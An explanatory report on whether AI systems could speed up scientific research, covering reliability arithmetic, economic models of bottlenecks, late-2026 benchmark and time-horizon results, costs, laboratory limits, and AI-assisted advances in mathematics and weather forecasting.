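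AI would also have to be cheap, because a capability has little economic effect if people can do the same work for less. In Jones's model, a laboratory uses AI for a task only if AI produces at least as much per dollar as a researcher does. A system that produces half as much per hour as a researcher is still worth using if it costs a quarter as much per hour. This reasoning applies to tasks such as labelling images, where quantity can make up for lower productivity, but not to proving theorems, where two half-finished proofs don't add up to a complete one.

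Operating laboratory equipment is much easier than general physical work. A laboratory robot handles standard containers in a room designed for it, while a robot plumber has to handle pipes and spaces that differ from home to home. AI can also direct experiments without robots by telling human technicians what to do, although the technicians' speed then limits how fast the work goes.

### Why small error rates ruin long jobs

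Long independent work depends on reliability in a way that simple arithmetic can show. If an AI system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

chance of success = *p*ⁿ

An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 100-step job about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

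*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a job can be. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job, and at 99.9 percent it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step job. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show in a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible job ten times as long.

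Self-checking helps by removing some errors before they cause damage. If the system repairs half of its mistakes and adds no new ones, its error rate per step falls from 1 to 0.5 percent and the 100-step job succeeds 61 percent of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, the success rate is 90 percent.

Repairing nine in ten errors is difficult because the system has to detect that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. If it does each of these correctly 80 percent of the time, it repairs only about half of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks for AI, describes a comparison of three models in which the most accurate repaired only 17 percent of its own errors, while the weakest, GPT-3.5, repaired 27 percent. The errors the stronger model still made may have been harder to spot. At a repair rate of 17 percent, the 100-step job would succeed 43 percent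 of the time, little better than with no checking.

Independent checks can do much better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate AI agent and sampled answers until one led every other answer by *k* votes. They also threw out answers with warning signs such as the wrong format. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability:

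*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99 percent and a lead of four votes, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million moves. The system would then solve the whole puzzle about 99 percent of the time, and in the experiment it did so without an error. But the puzzle is already divided into small steps, each with one correct answer that different agents can agree on. Few research projects can be divided like this, and voting doesn't help when most agents make the same mistake.

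Uncorrected errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more of them. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Self-checking therefore helps more than the simple formula implies, because correcting an early error also makes later errors less likely.

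The error rate may change during a job even without planted mistakes. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* presents the philosopher Toby Ord's model, in which the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, as in radioactive decay. Ord revised it in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton's analysis found that the risk falls as a task continues. This makes AI better at very long tasks than the constant-risk model implies, but worse at short ones.

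The difference is largest where users want near-perfect results. If a system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, the constant model predicts that it would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. Under Hamilton's curve, those tasks would have to be about half a minute long. Under another curve, which fits the data slightly better, they could be about ten minutes long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task AI can do with 99 percent reliability, although much useful work requires that reliability.

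Doing a task once is also easier than doing it every time. A system that succeeds in 80 percent of independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that larger models were generally safer and gave more accurate confidence estimates, but were often less consistent from one attempt to the next.

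### Marginal returns to intelligence

Even perfectly reliable AI would speed up research only as far as the other inputs allowed. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

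He lists five factors that could hold progress back once intelligence is plentiful:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow change down. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
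- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computing requires.

Extra intelligence sometimes does little to improve forecasts of chaotic systems. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

Several of these limits could loosen over time. AI might develop cell experiments that replace animal studies, design a better particle accelerator or help improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects the limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and less as it finds ways around them. He rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He also thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because the same limits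 will apply to what the better AI can do.

Jones built a formal model of the marginal returns to intelligence. In it, a laboratory spends a fixed budget on many research tasks, some of which AI can do. The speed of progress depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks. Jones measures bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another. When the elasticity is below one, scarce tasks limit total output.

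A small improvement in AI speeds up progress in proportion to the share of the research budget spent on AI and other machines. If half the budget is spent on them, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up progress by 0.5 percent. As AI improves, laboratories need to spend less on the tasks it does, so that share shrinks and each further improvement helps less.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks in a field, starts out exactly as cost-effective as people, and the elasticity is 0.5. Jones's equations then imply these speeds:

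| AI's productivity at its tasks | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Same as people | 1 |
| 10 times higher | 2.3 |
| 100 times higher | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 4 |

If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks and were only ten times as productive as people, progress would be 6.8 times as fast. That is faster than if AI had unlimited intelligence but could do only half the tasks. Once AI is much better than people at part of a research process, learning to do the rest matters far more than becoming even smarter.

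The model probably underestimates how much the physical delays on Amodei's list would slow research. It assumes that a laboratory can spend what it saves on more staff for the remaining tasks, but extra staff can't finish a one-year animal study in a month.

### Which abilities each benefit needs

The forecast benefits differ greatly in how many of these abilities they require. The entries below are judgements based on the thresholds and models above:

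| Ability | New theorems | Faster drug discovery | 1 percentage point of extra growth | Growth above 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reasoning | Essential | Essential | Helpful, but ordinary competence may be enough | Essential in many fields |
| Choosing good problems | Needed for new theories, not for famous open problems | Essential | Rarely needed | Essential if research drives the growth |
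| Long independent work | Hours to days | Weeks or more | Minutes to hours, with people in charge | Days to weeks |
| Reliability | Can be low if a computer checks the proof | High, since errors waste experiments | Moderate, if people check the work | High, with little human checking |
| Low cost at scale | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Essential |
| Operating laboratory equipment | Not needed | Essential, unless people run the experiments | Not needed | Essential if research drives the growth |
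| General physical skill | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Disputed |

Proving new theorems requires the fewest abilities because a computer can check a formal proof. A system that finds a proof in one of every 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in 300, and the checker rejects the failures. Drug discovery has no equally quick check. If AI picks the wrong protein for a drug to act on, researchers may spend months on experiments before they find out.

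An extra percentage point of growth may need little more ability than AI had in late 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic published estimates based on how people had used its Claude models in November 2025. If such use became widespread, the time saved would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. Allowing for tasks that Claude failed reduced the estimate by a third or more, to 1.2 points for the chat product and 1.0 for the programming interface, which mostly serves businesses and typically handles harder tasks. These figures are uncertain because Claude itself estimated the time savings and success rates. They also measure labour productivity, not GDP.

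Human help made these systems more useful than their abilities alone would suggest. In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, the main model in Anthropic's sample succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. In the chat product, it had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes part of the difference to users who split up the work and corrected mistakes, and part to users choosing tasks they expected the model to complete.

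For growth above 10 percent, AI would have to do a large part of the economy's work without such help. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the full study behind Anthropic's three scenarios. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, when growth reaches 15 percent a year. That is well above the scenario's four-year average because almost all of the effect comes after 2027.

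That scenario reaches 15 percent without rapid progress in robotics, which suggests that a short burst of growth doesn't require general physical skill, though lasting growth may. Korinek and colleagues end their analysis in 2030 largely because they leave out robotics. In their model, physical tasks limit research so much that faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent in total by 2030.

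## How close are today's systems to those abilities?

By late 2026 the best AI systems could do expert calculations and design small experiments at least as well as specialists. They could also complete some software tasks that take a person more than three working days. They still made simple mistakes too often to work unchecked, and they were weak at deciding what to study. Most of this evidence comes from tests whose answers a computer can check, so it covers open-ended jobs and physical work poorly.

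### Expert calculation

Theoretical physics is a good test of expert reasoning because many of its problems have a single answer that nobody could guess. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. One problem is to take a published calculation about black strings (stretched-out relatives of black holes) in five dimensions and find the matching result in four. A researcher who worked on the original calculation took about a day to adapt it.

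The AI agents worked without hints, but could write programs and, in one version of the test, search the web. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly, at an average cost of under $3 each, while the openly available model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored only 54 percent. Without web access, Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both scored 92 percent, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature.

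Solving these problems means applying known techniques to new cases. Chandra and colleagues left out important open problems because they wanted contributors to publish such results themselves. They also point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after building a theory, asking a good question about it and turning that question into one that a calculation can answer. This may be why AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, where someone had already stated the question, before it produced a comparable advance in physical theory.

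A second physics test gave much lower scores. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could derive published results and work out what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. The models fully solved between 49 and 68 percent of the derivations and, without tools, between 19 and 74 percent of the problems with changed conditions. Tools helped four of the five models with the changed conditions, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. PHYRD grades a solution part by part, whereas TheoPhysEval checks only the final number, so an agent could score well on TheoPhysEval with gaps in its reasoning. The tests also used different models and problems, so grading may explain only part of the difference in scores.

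### Designing experiments

Research judgement is harder to test, because the quality of an experiment becomes clear only after someone runs it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used AI research because experiments in that field can take minutes or hours. They gave each model eight problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, they had the model propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code.

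Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tried each problem, using the same AI programmer but no AI help with their decisions. Every attempt could use one high-end AI chip for up to 40 hours. The best human attempt at each problem then set the standard:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score

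If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results often differed by orders of magnitude between problems.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, and that rate has not accelerated. Models are therefore getting much faster at reaching results that experts can already reach, but improving more slowly at going beyond those results.

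The models also showed little originality. An AI grader sorted 540 of their submissions by how much each submission borrowed from published work, and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so this doesn't show that people were more inventive. Forty hours of computing on one chip may be too little to invent something new, or the problems may not have required it.

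People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Such checks matter more in biology, where measurements are noisy and a false lead can waste months.

The problems also differed from most research in that each came with a quick and accurate score, which a scientist studying a disease seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also always had the score, so a fair comparison would probably favour the model more.

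### Choosing what to study

TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can find a good one. METR came closer to testing this in November 2026, when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on human opinion about quality, which is a weaker standard than a measured result.

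AI companies still leave these choices to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

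Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that larger models alone won't solve the problem, and that training on published papers and human preferences pushes models towards the consensus of a field. They asked 12 leading models from four companies for hypotheses in two areas of natural science and found that the models proposed similar ideas. If that holds widely, a million copies of an AI would explore far fewer ideas than a million scientists, which would weaken the case for Amodei's "country of geniuses". However, the experiment doesn't show that the shared ideas were bad, and someone could instruct the copies to pursue different ones.

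### Long independent work

The best-known measure of how well AI systems work independently is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and defines each task's length as the time a skilled person takes, which it records or estimates. The model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline to find the length at which it reaches 50 percent.

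The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested, and they were also improving on work that is harder to score.

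A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of 27-hour tasks, and the user may not know which half without checking. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for 27 hours. Under Ord's constant-risk model, 27 hours at 50 percent success corresponds to about nine hours at 80 percent. The horizon at 99 percent is still unknown. Measuring it would require a test in which far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks are faulty, since even a perfect system would fail those.

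The criterion also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. A program that runs but quietly corrupts data could do far more harm than one that doesn't run, but both count as one failed task. And the tasks are self-contained, whereas a month of ordinary work usually involves colleagues, changing instructions and information that nobody has written down.

### From a day of work to a year

If the trend continues, the time needed to reach a longer horizon is:

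months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 27 hours)

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours and a year is about 2,000. Reaching a month therefore takes 2.6 doublings and reaching a year takes 6.2. The dates below count from November 2026 and use three doubling times that METR has reported:

| Doubling time | A month of work | A year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (trend since 2024, estimated in January 2026) | Mid-2027 | May 2028 |
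| 3.6 months (latest estimate) | August 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months (average from 2019 to 2025) | May 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Even on the slowest trend, AI would reach a one-year horizon well before 2035, at least on tasks like METR's. That is longer than the "days or weeks" in Amodei's definition, but only at a 50 percent success rate. If users need 80 percent, each date comes 1.6 doublings later under the constant-risk model, or about six months at the most recent doubling rate.

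The starting point is uncertain because long tasks are hard to measure. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three doublings above the bottom, which equals about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. The November test added much longer tasks to reduce this problem.

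Choosing different tasks also changes the trend. When METR revised its test in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the new test gave older models lower scores. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models passed through this range quickly. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was a much bigger step than going from three minutes to 30 minutes, although both multiply the horizon by ten. This casts some doubt on the older part of the trend, but less on the recent part, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

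The trend could slow if it depends on training that suits tasks with easily checked answers. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in those two areas and warned that progress in other kinds of work might not have sped up as much. Year-long projects also give feedback slowly, so developers can't train a model on thousands of them as they can with short programming tasks.

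Progress could also speed up, because AI now helps to build its successors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. However, in a separate evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

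### Performance in real jobs

AI does much worse on real work than METR's 27-hour figure suggests. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that when its staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent of them. Since that is close to half, the agents' time horizon on this work was roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure.

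OpenAI's agents did much better at some types of work than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. An average across tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do a particular job.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with projections based on METR's data. For the same models, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available in September, the projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that AI could complete tasks of only about 12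 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google 80 percent of the time.

Part of this gap comes from Naam's projection, which estimates horizons from a general index of AI capability. The projected 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours in September is almost the same as the 50 percent horizon METR measured in November, so it is almost certainly too long. If the true figure is closer to the nine hours implied by the constant-risk model, it is still more than 40 times OpenAI's. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the agents' tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead. Neither seems likely to explain a 40-fold difference on its own, but together with differences in the tasks they could explain much of it.

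*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, where Hong works. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. One research group's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but they are close to the kind of desk work that should be easiest for AI.

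AI can still make people much faster without meeting that standard. In a pilot experiment for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covered a single task and did not compare either model with working without AI, but it suggests that better models can save time well before they can work alone.

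### Reliability on easy questions

AI systems that solve research problems still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by researchers at Google, contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, some in text and some with images. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to answer every question in a group correctly on every try.

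Small error rates compound here, as they do over a long job. A model that gets 97 percent of questions right would get all four in a group right only 89 percent of the time, even if each were asked only once. When a model had several tries, it almost always found the right answer at least once, so the problem was inconsistency more than missing ability. A system that could recognise its own correct answers would do much better.

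The score probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers based the questions on ones that at least one model had already got wrong. But the errors aren't limited to hard problems, so users can't avoid them by giving AI only easy work. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. Many scientific jobs depend on reading images, such as microscope slides and instrument displays, so this weakness affects laboratory work more than mathematics.

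### Cost

Cost is no longer the main obstacle for many desk tasks. In TasteVal, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, while an average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly salary. The physics problems cost less than $3 each, for work that might take an expert a day. An AI system that succeeded only half the time would still be far cheaper per correct answer, if checking the answers was also cheap.

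But checking is often expensive. If an expert spends two hours verifying a $3 answer at $119 an hour, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn used, the checked answer costs $241. Total spending can also be high even when each task is cheap, because people find more uses for cheap work. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers were each using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day in November 2026. Over 250 working days, that would cost almost $6 million per researcher, so even a well-funded laboratory could afford it for only some of its staff. Amodei's millions of copies would have to run much more cheaply or produce much more valuable work.

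### Laboratory and physical work

The tests above all take place on a computer, so they don't directly measure physical skill. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who do hands-on work, in fields including nuclear fusion, neuroscience and primate behaviour. At least five used AI every day, but the group saw three obstacles to using it in their physical work.

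Researchers who implant sensors in the brains of rodents didn't want to risk an AI error during surgery. It is also hard to consult a chatbot while working with sterile equipment or hiking through a forest. Another obstacle was tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't easily put into words. Some fusion researchers, for example, judge by feel whether they are handling a tiny fuel capsule correctly.

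Robots could remove some of these obstacles, and robot arms can already move and dilute liquids. Hou and colleagues say such systems are expensive, inflexible and mostly limited to large industrial sites. Most academic laboratories still do this work by hand. A standard procedure repeated thousands of times is therefore easier to automate than an experiment that changes every week.

The interviews involved a small group of scientists, most of whom had chatbots in mind, not the newest robots, so the interviews are better evidence about why scientists don't use AI at the bench than about what the best machines can do. The scientists also wanted fairly modest help from AI, with monitoring experiments, organising a laboratory's knowledge and doing chores, and generally preferred to keep the scientific work for themselves.

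Amodei suggests that an AI scientist could have people carry out its lab work. This would avoid the need for better robots, but the AI would still need tacit knowledge. Bisht and colleagues point out that papers rarely record which methods fail, which suppliers' chemicals are inconsistent or which published recipes need adjusting. An AI trained on those papers could give a technician clear instructions that don't work.

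Laboratories could supply part of the missing knowledge by recording their failures. In a 2016 experiment that Bisht and colleagues cite, a machine learning model trained on unpublished failed attempts was better than experienced chemists at predicting the right conditions for making new crystals. Such records don't help with skills that depend on touch, however.

General physical skill, such as the skill needed for household repairs, is probably further away still. Chatbots' mistakes with images make it unlikely that progress in reasoning alone will produce a capable household robot. A robot wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes, though, since it can use other sensors and specially trained vision systems.

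### Verdicts for late 2026

These verdicts compare the best systems with the abilities the larger forecasts require. "Nearly met" means AI has the ability in favourable conditions but not yet across the range of work the forecasts assume.

| Ability | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reasoning | Met for well-posed problems | 98% on research calculations in physics, but weaker when graders check the whole argument |
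| Designing experiments | Nearly met | More efficient than experts on small AI projects with quick, clear scores |
| Choosing good problems | Not met | People still set the priorities, and METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful |
| Long independent work | Nearly met | 27 hours on checkable tasks at 50% success, but about three hours on OpenAI's own research |
| Reliability | Not met | 86% when the best models must answer easy questions correctly every time |
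| Complete professional jobs | Not met | No model reached the standard of an Epoch AI employee |
| Low cost at scale | Nearly met | Far cheaper than experts per attempt, but human checking and heavy use are expensive |
| Operating laboratory equipment | Not met for varied work | Robot arms suit large, standard procedures, and most academic laboratories work by hand |
| General physical skill | Unknown, probably not met | Computer-based tests don't measure it, and basic visual perception is still unreliable |

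## Which sciences speed up most when reasoning becomes cheap?

AI now reasons well about clearly stated problems but can't yet do varied laboratory work. It should therefore speed up research most in fields where scientists can test ideas quickly and cheaply. Bisht and colleagues point out that some tests take far more time and effort than others. Software can check a formal proof within seconds. Simulating a new material takes hours and gives only a rough guide to whether the material is stable. Making a sample can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

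The table orders four fields outside biology by the cost of checking an idea. The times for weather and physics are rough estimates.

| Field | Usual test of an idea | Time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Proof checker or expert reader | Seconds to weeks |
| Weather forecasting | Past weather, then the coming days' weather | Minutes to days |
| Materials science | Simulation, then a physical sample | Hours to months |
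| Experimental physics | Measurement with a scarce instrument | Months to years, including the wait |

### How much faster can a project run?

Suppose a ten-month project consists of six months of reasoning, such as reading, planning, programming and analysis, and four months of experiments. If AI makes the reasoning instant, the project still takes four months. It runs 2.5 times as fast, and no further improvement in reasoning speed can help. In general:

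speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Here *s* is the share of time that reasoning takes and *k* is how many times faster the reasoning becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If *s* is 60 percent, making reasoning ten times as fast makes the project 2.2 times as fast, while instant reasoning would make it 2.5 times as fast. The maximum speed-up is 10 if reasoning takes 90 percent of the time, and 100 if it takes 99 percent.

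The 2.5-fold limit assumes the experiments stay the same. If better reasoning lets the team skip half of them, the project takes two months, a fivefold speedup. In laboratory sciences, AI's ability to choose better experiments may therefore matter more than its speed.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives somewhat more, and conjectured that for large *n*, the number of pairs always stays below *n* raised to any fixed power greater than 1. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with more pairs than *n* raised to one such power.

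Points on a square grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The AI replaced these numbers with a sequence of ever larger number systems that contain many more differences of length one. Number theorists already knew how to build such systems, but few people expected them to matter for points in a plane.

The model produced this proof in one attempt when OpenAI tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then checked, simplified and generalised the argument in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Their version proves a lower bound of *n* raised to a power only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Will Sawin, one of the nine, increased the power to 1.014.

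Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks experts missed the construction because few people would spend a long time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, take the generalised grid seriously, and also know the relevant number theory. AI has broad knowledge and will work on unpromising ideas.

Timothy Gowers, who also contributed, at first thought the conjecture had been proved and was relieved to learn that the result was a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. But he also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

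Events since May support that prediction. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists later results. In one, from November, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The September result that Todd counted as solving a Millennium Prize problem seems to have been a proof about fluid flow with an added force, which Liu considers much easier than the prize problem.

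OpenAI's October result in physics took more human work to interpret. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long used it without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and OpenAI's AI has now supplied that proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to lead the work of understanding them.

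A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof and published a statement in November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They explained that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but that it was harder to decide whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The result covers half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

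In theoretical computer science, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees in November. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the network's size. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, while they verified, simplified and clarified them.

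The algorithm settles a question that had been open for decades, but it will probably save little computing time. A linear-time algorithm that uses random choices has existed since the 1990s, and the best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor of less than five for any network that could exist. Quick progress in theory therefore doesn't guarantee a practical benefit of similar size.

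### What a computer can't check in a proof

Many of the new proofs come with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check doesn't establish that the theorem in the code is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. An obvious Lean version of this statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

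The Lean compiler accepts that false statement, although nobody could prove it. A more serious risk is that the Lean statement is true but weaker than the one in the paper. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

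Just reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. A computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the post's writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, calls the accumulation of such unchecked meanings "semantic debt" because later proofs build on them. Checking still takes far fewer resources in mathematics than in a laboratory.

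### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have decades of records for training and testing a model, and they can also test it each day on new weather that wasn't in the training data. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of data. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

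AI has since improved hurricane forecasts, and the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models in its forecasts since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that DeepMind's latest hurricane model is, on average, about as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts up to early September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days, but matched the official forecasts of their strength.

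These gains came from specialised models that learn patterns from data, so they aren't evidence of what cheap reasoning can do. But they show how quickly a field can move when it has a good archive and frequent feedback. An AI researcher that proposed a new forecasting method could test it on thousands of past days without waiting for new weather. The method would be hardest to test on the most extreme storms, because the records contain few of them.

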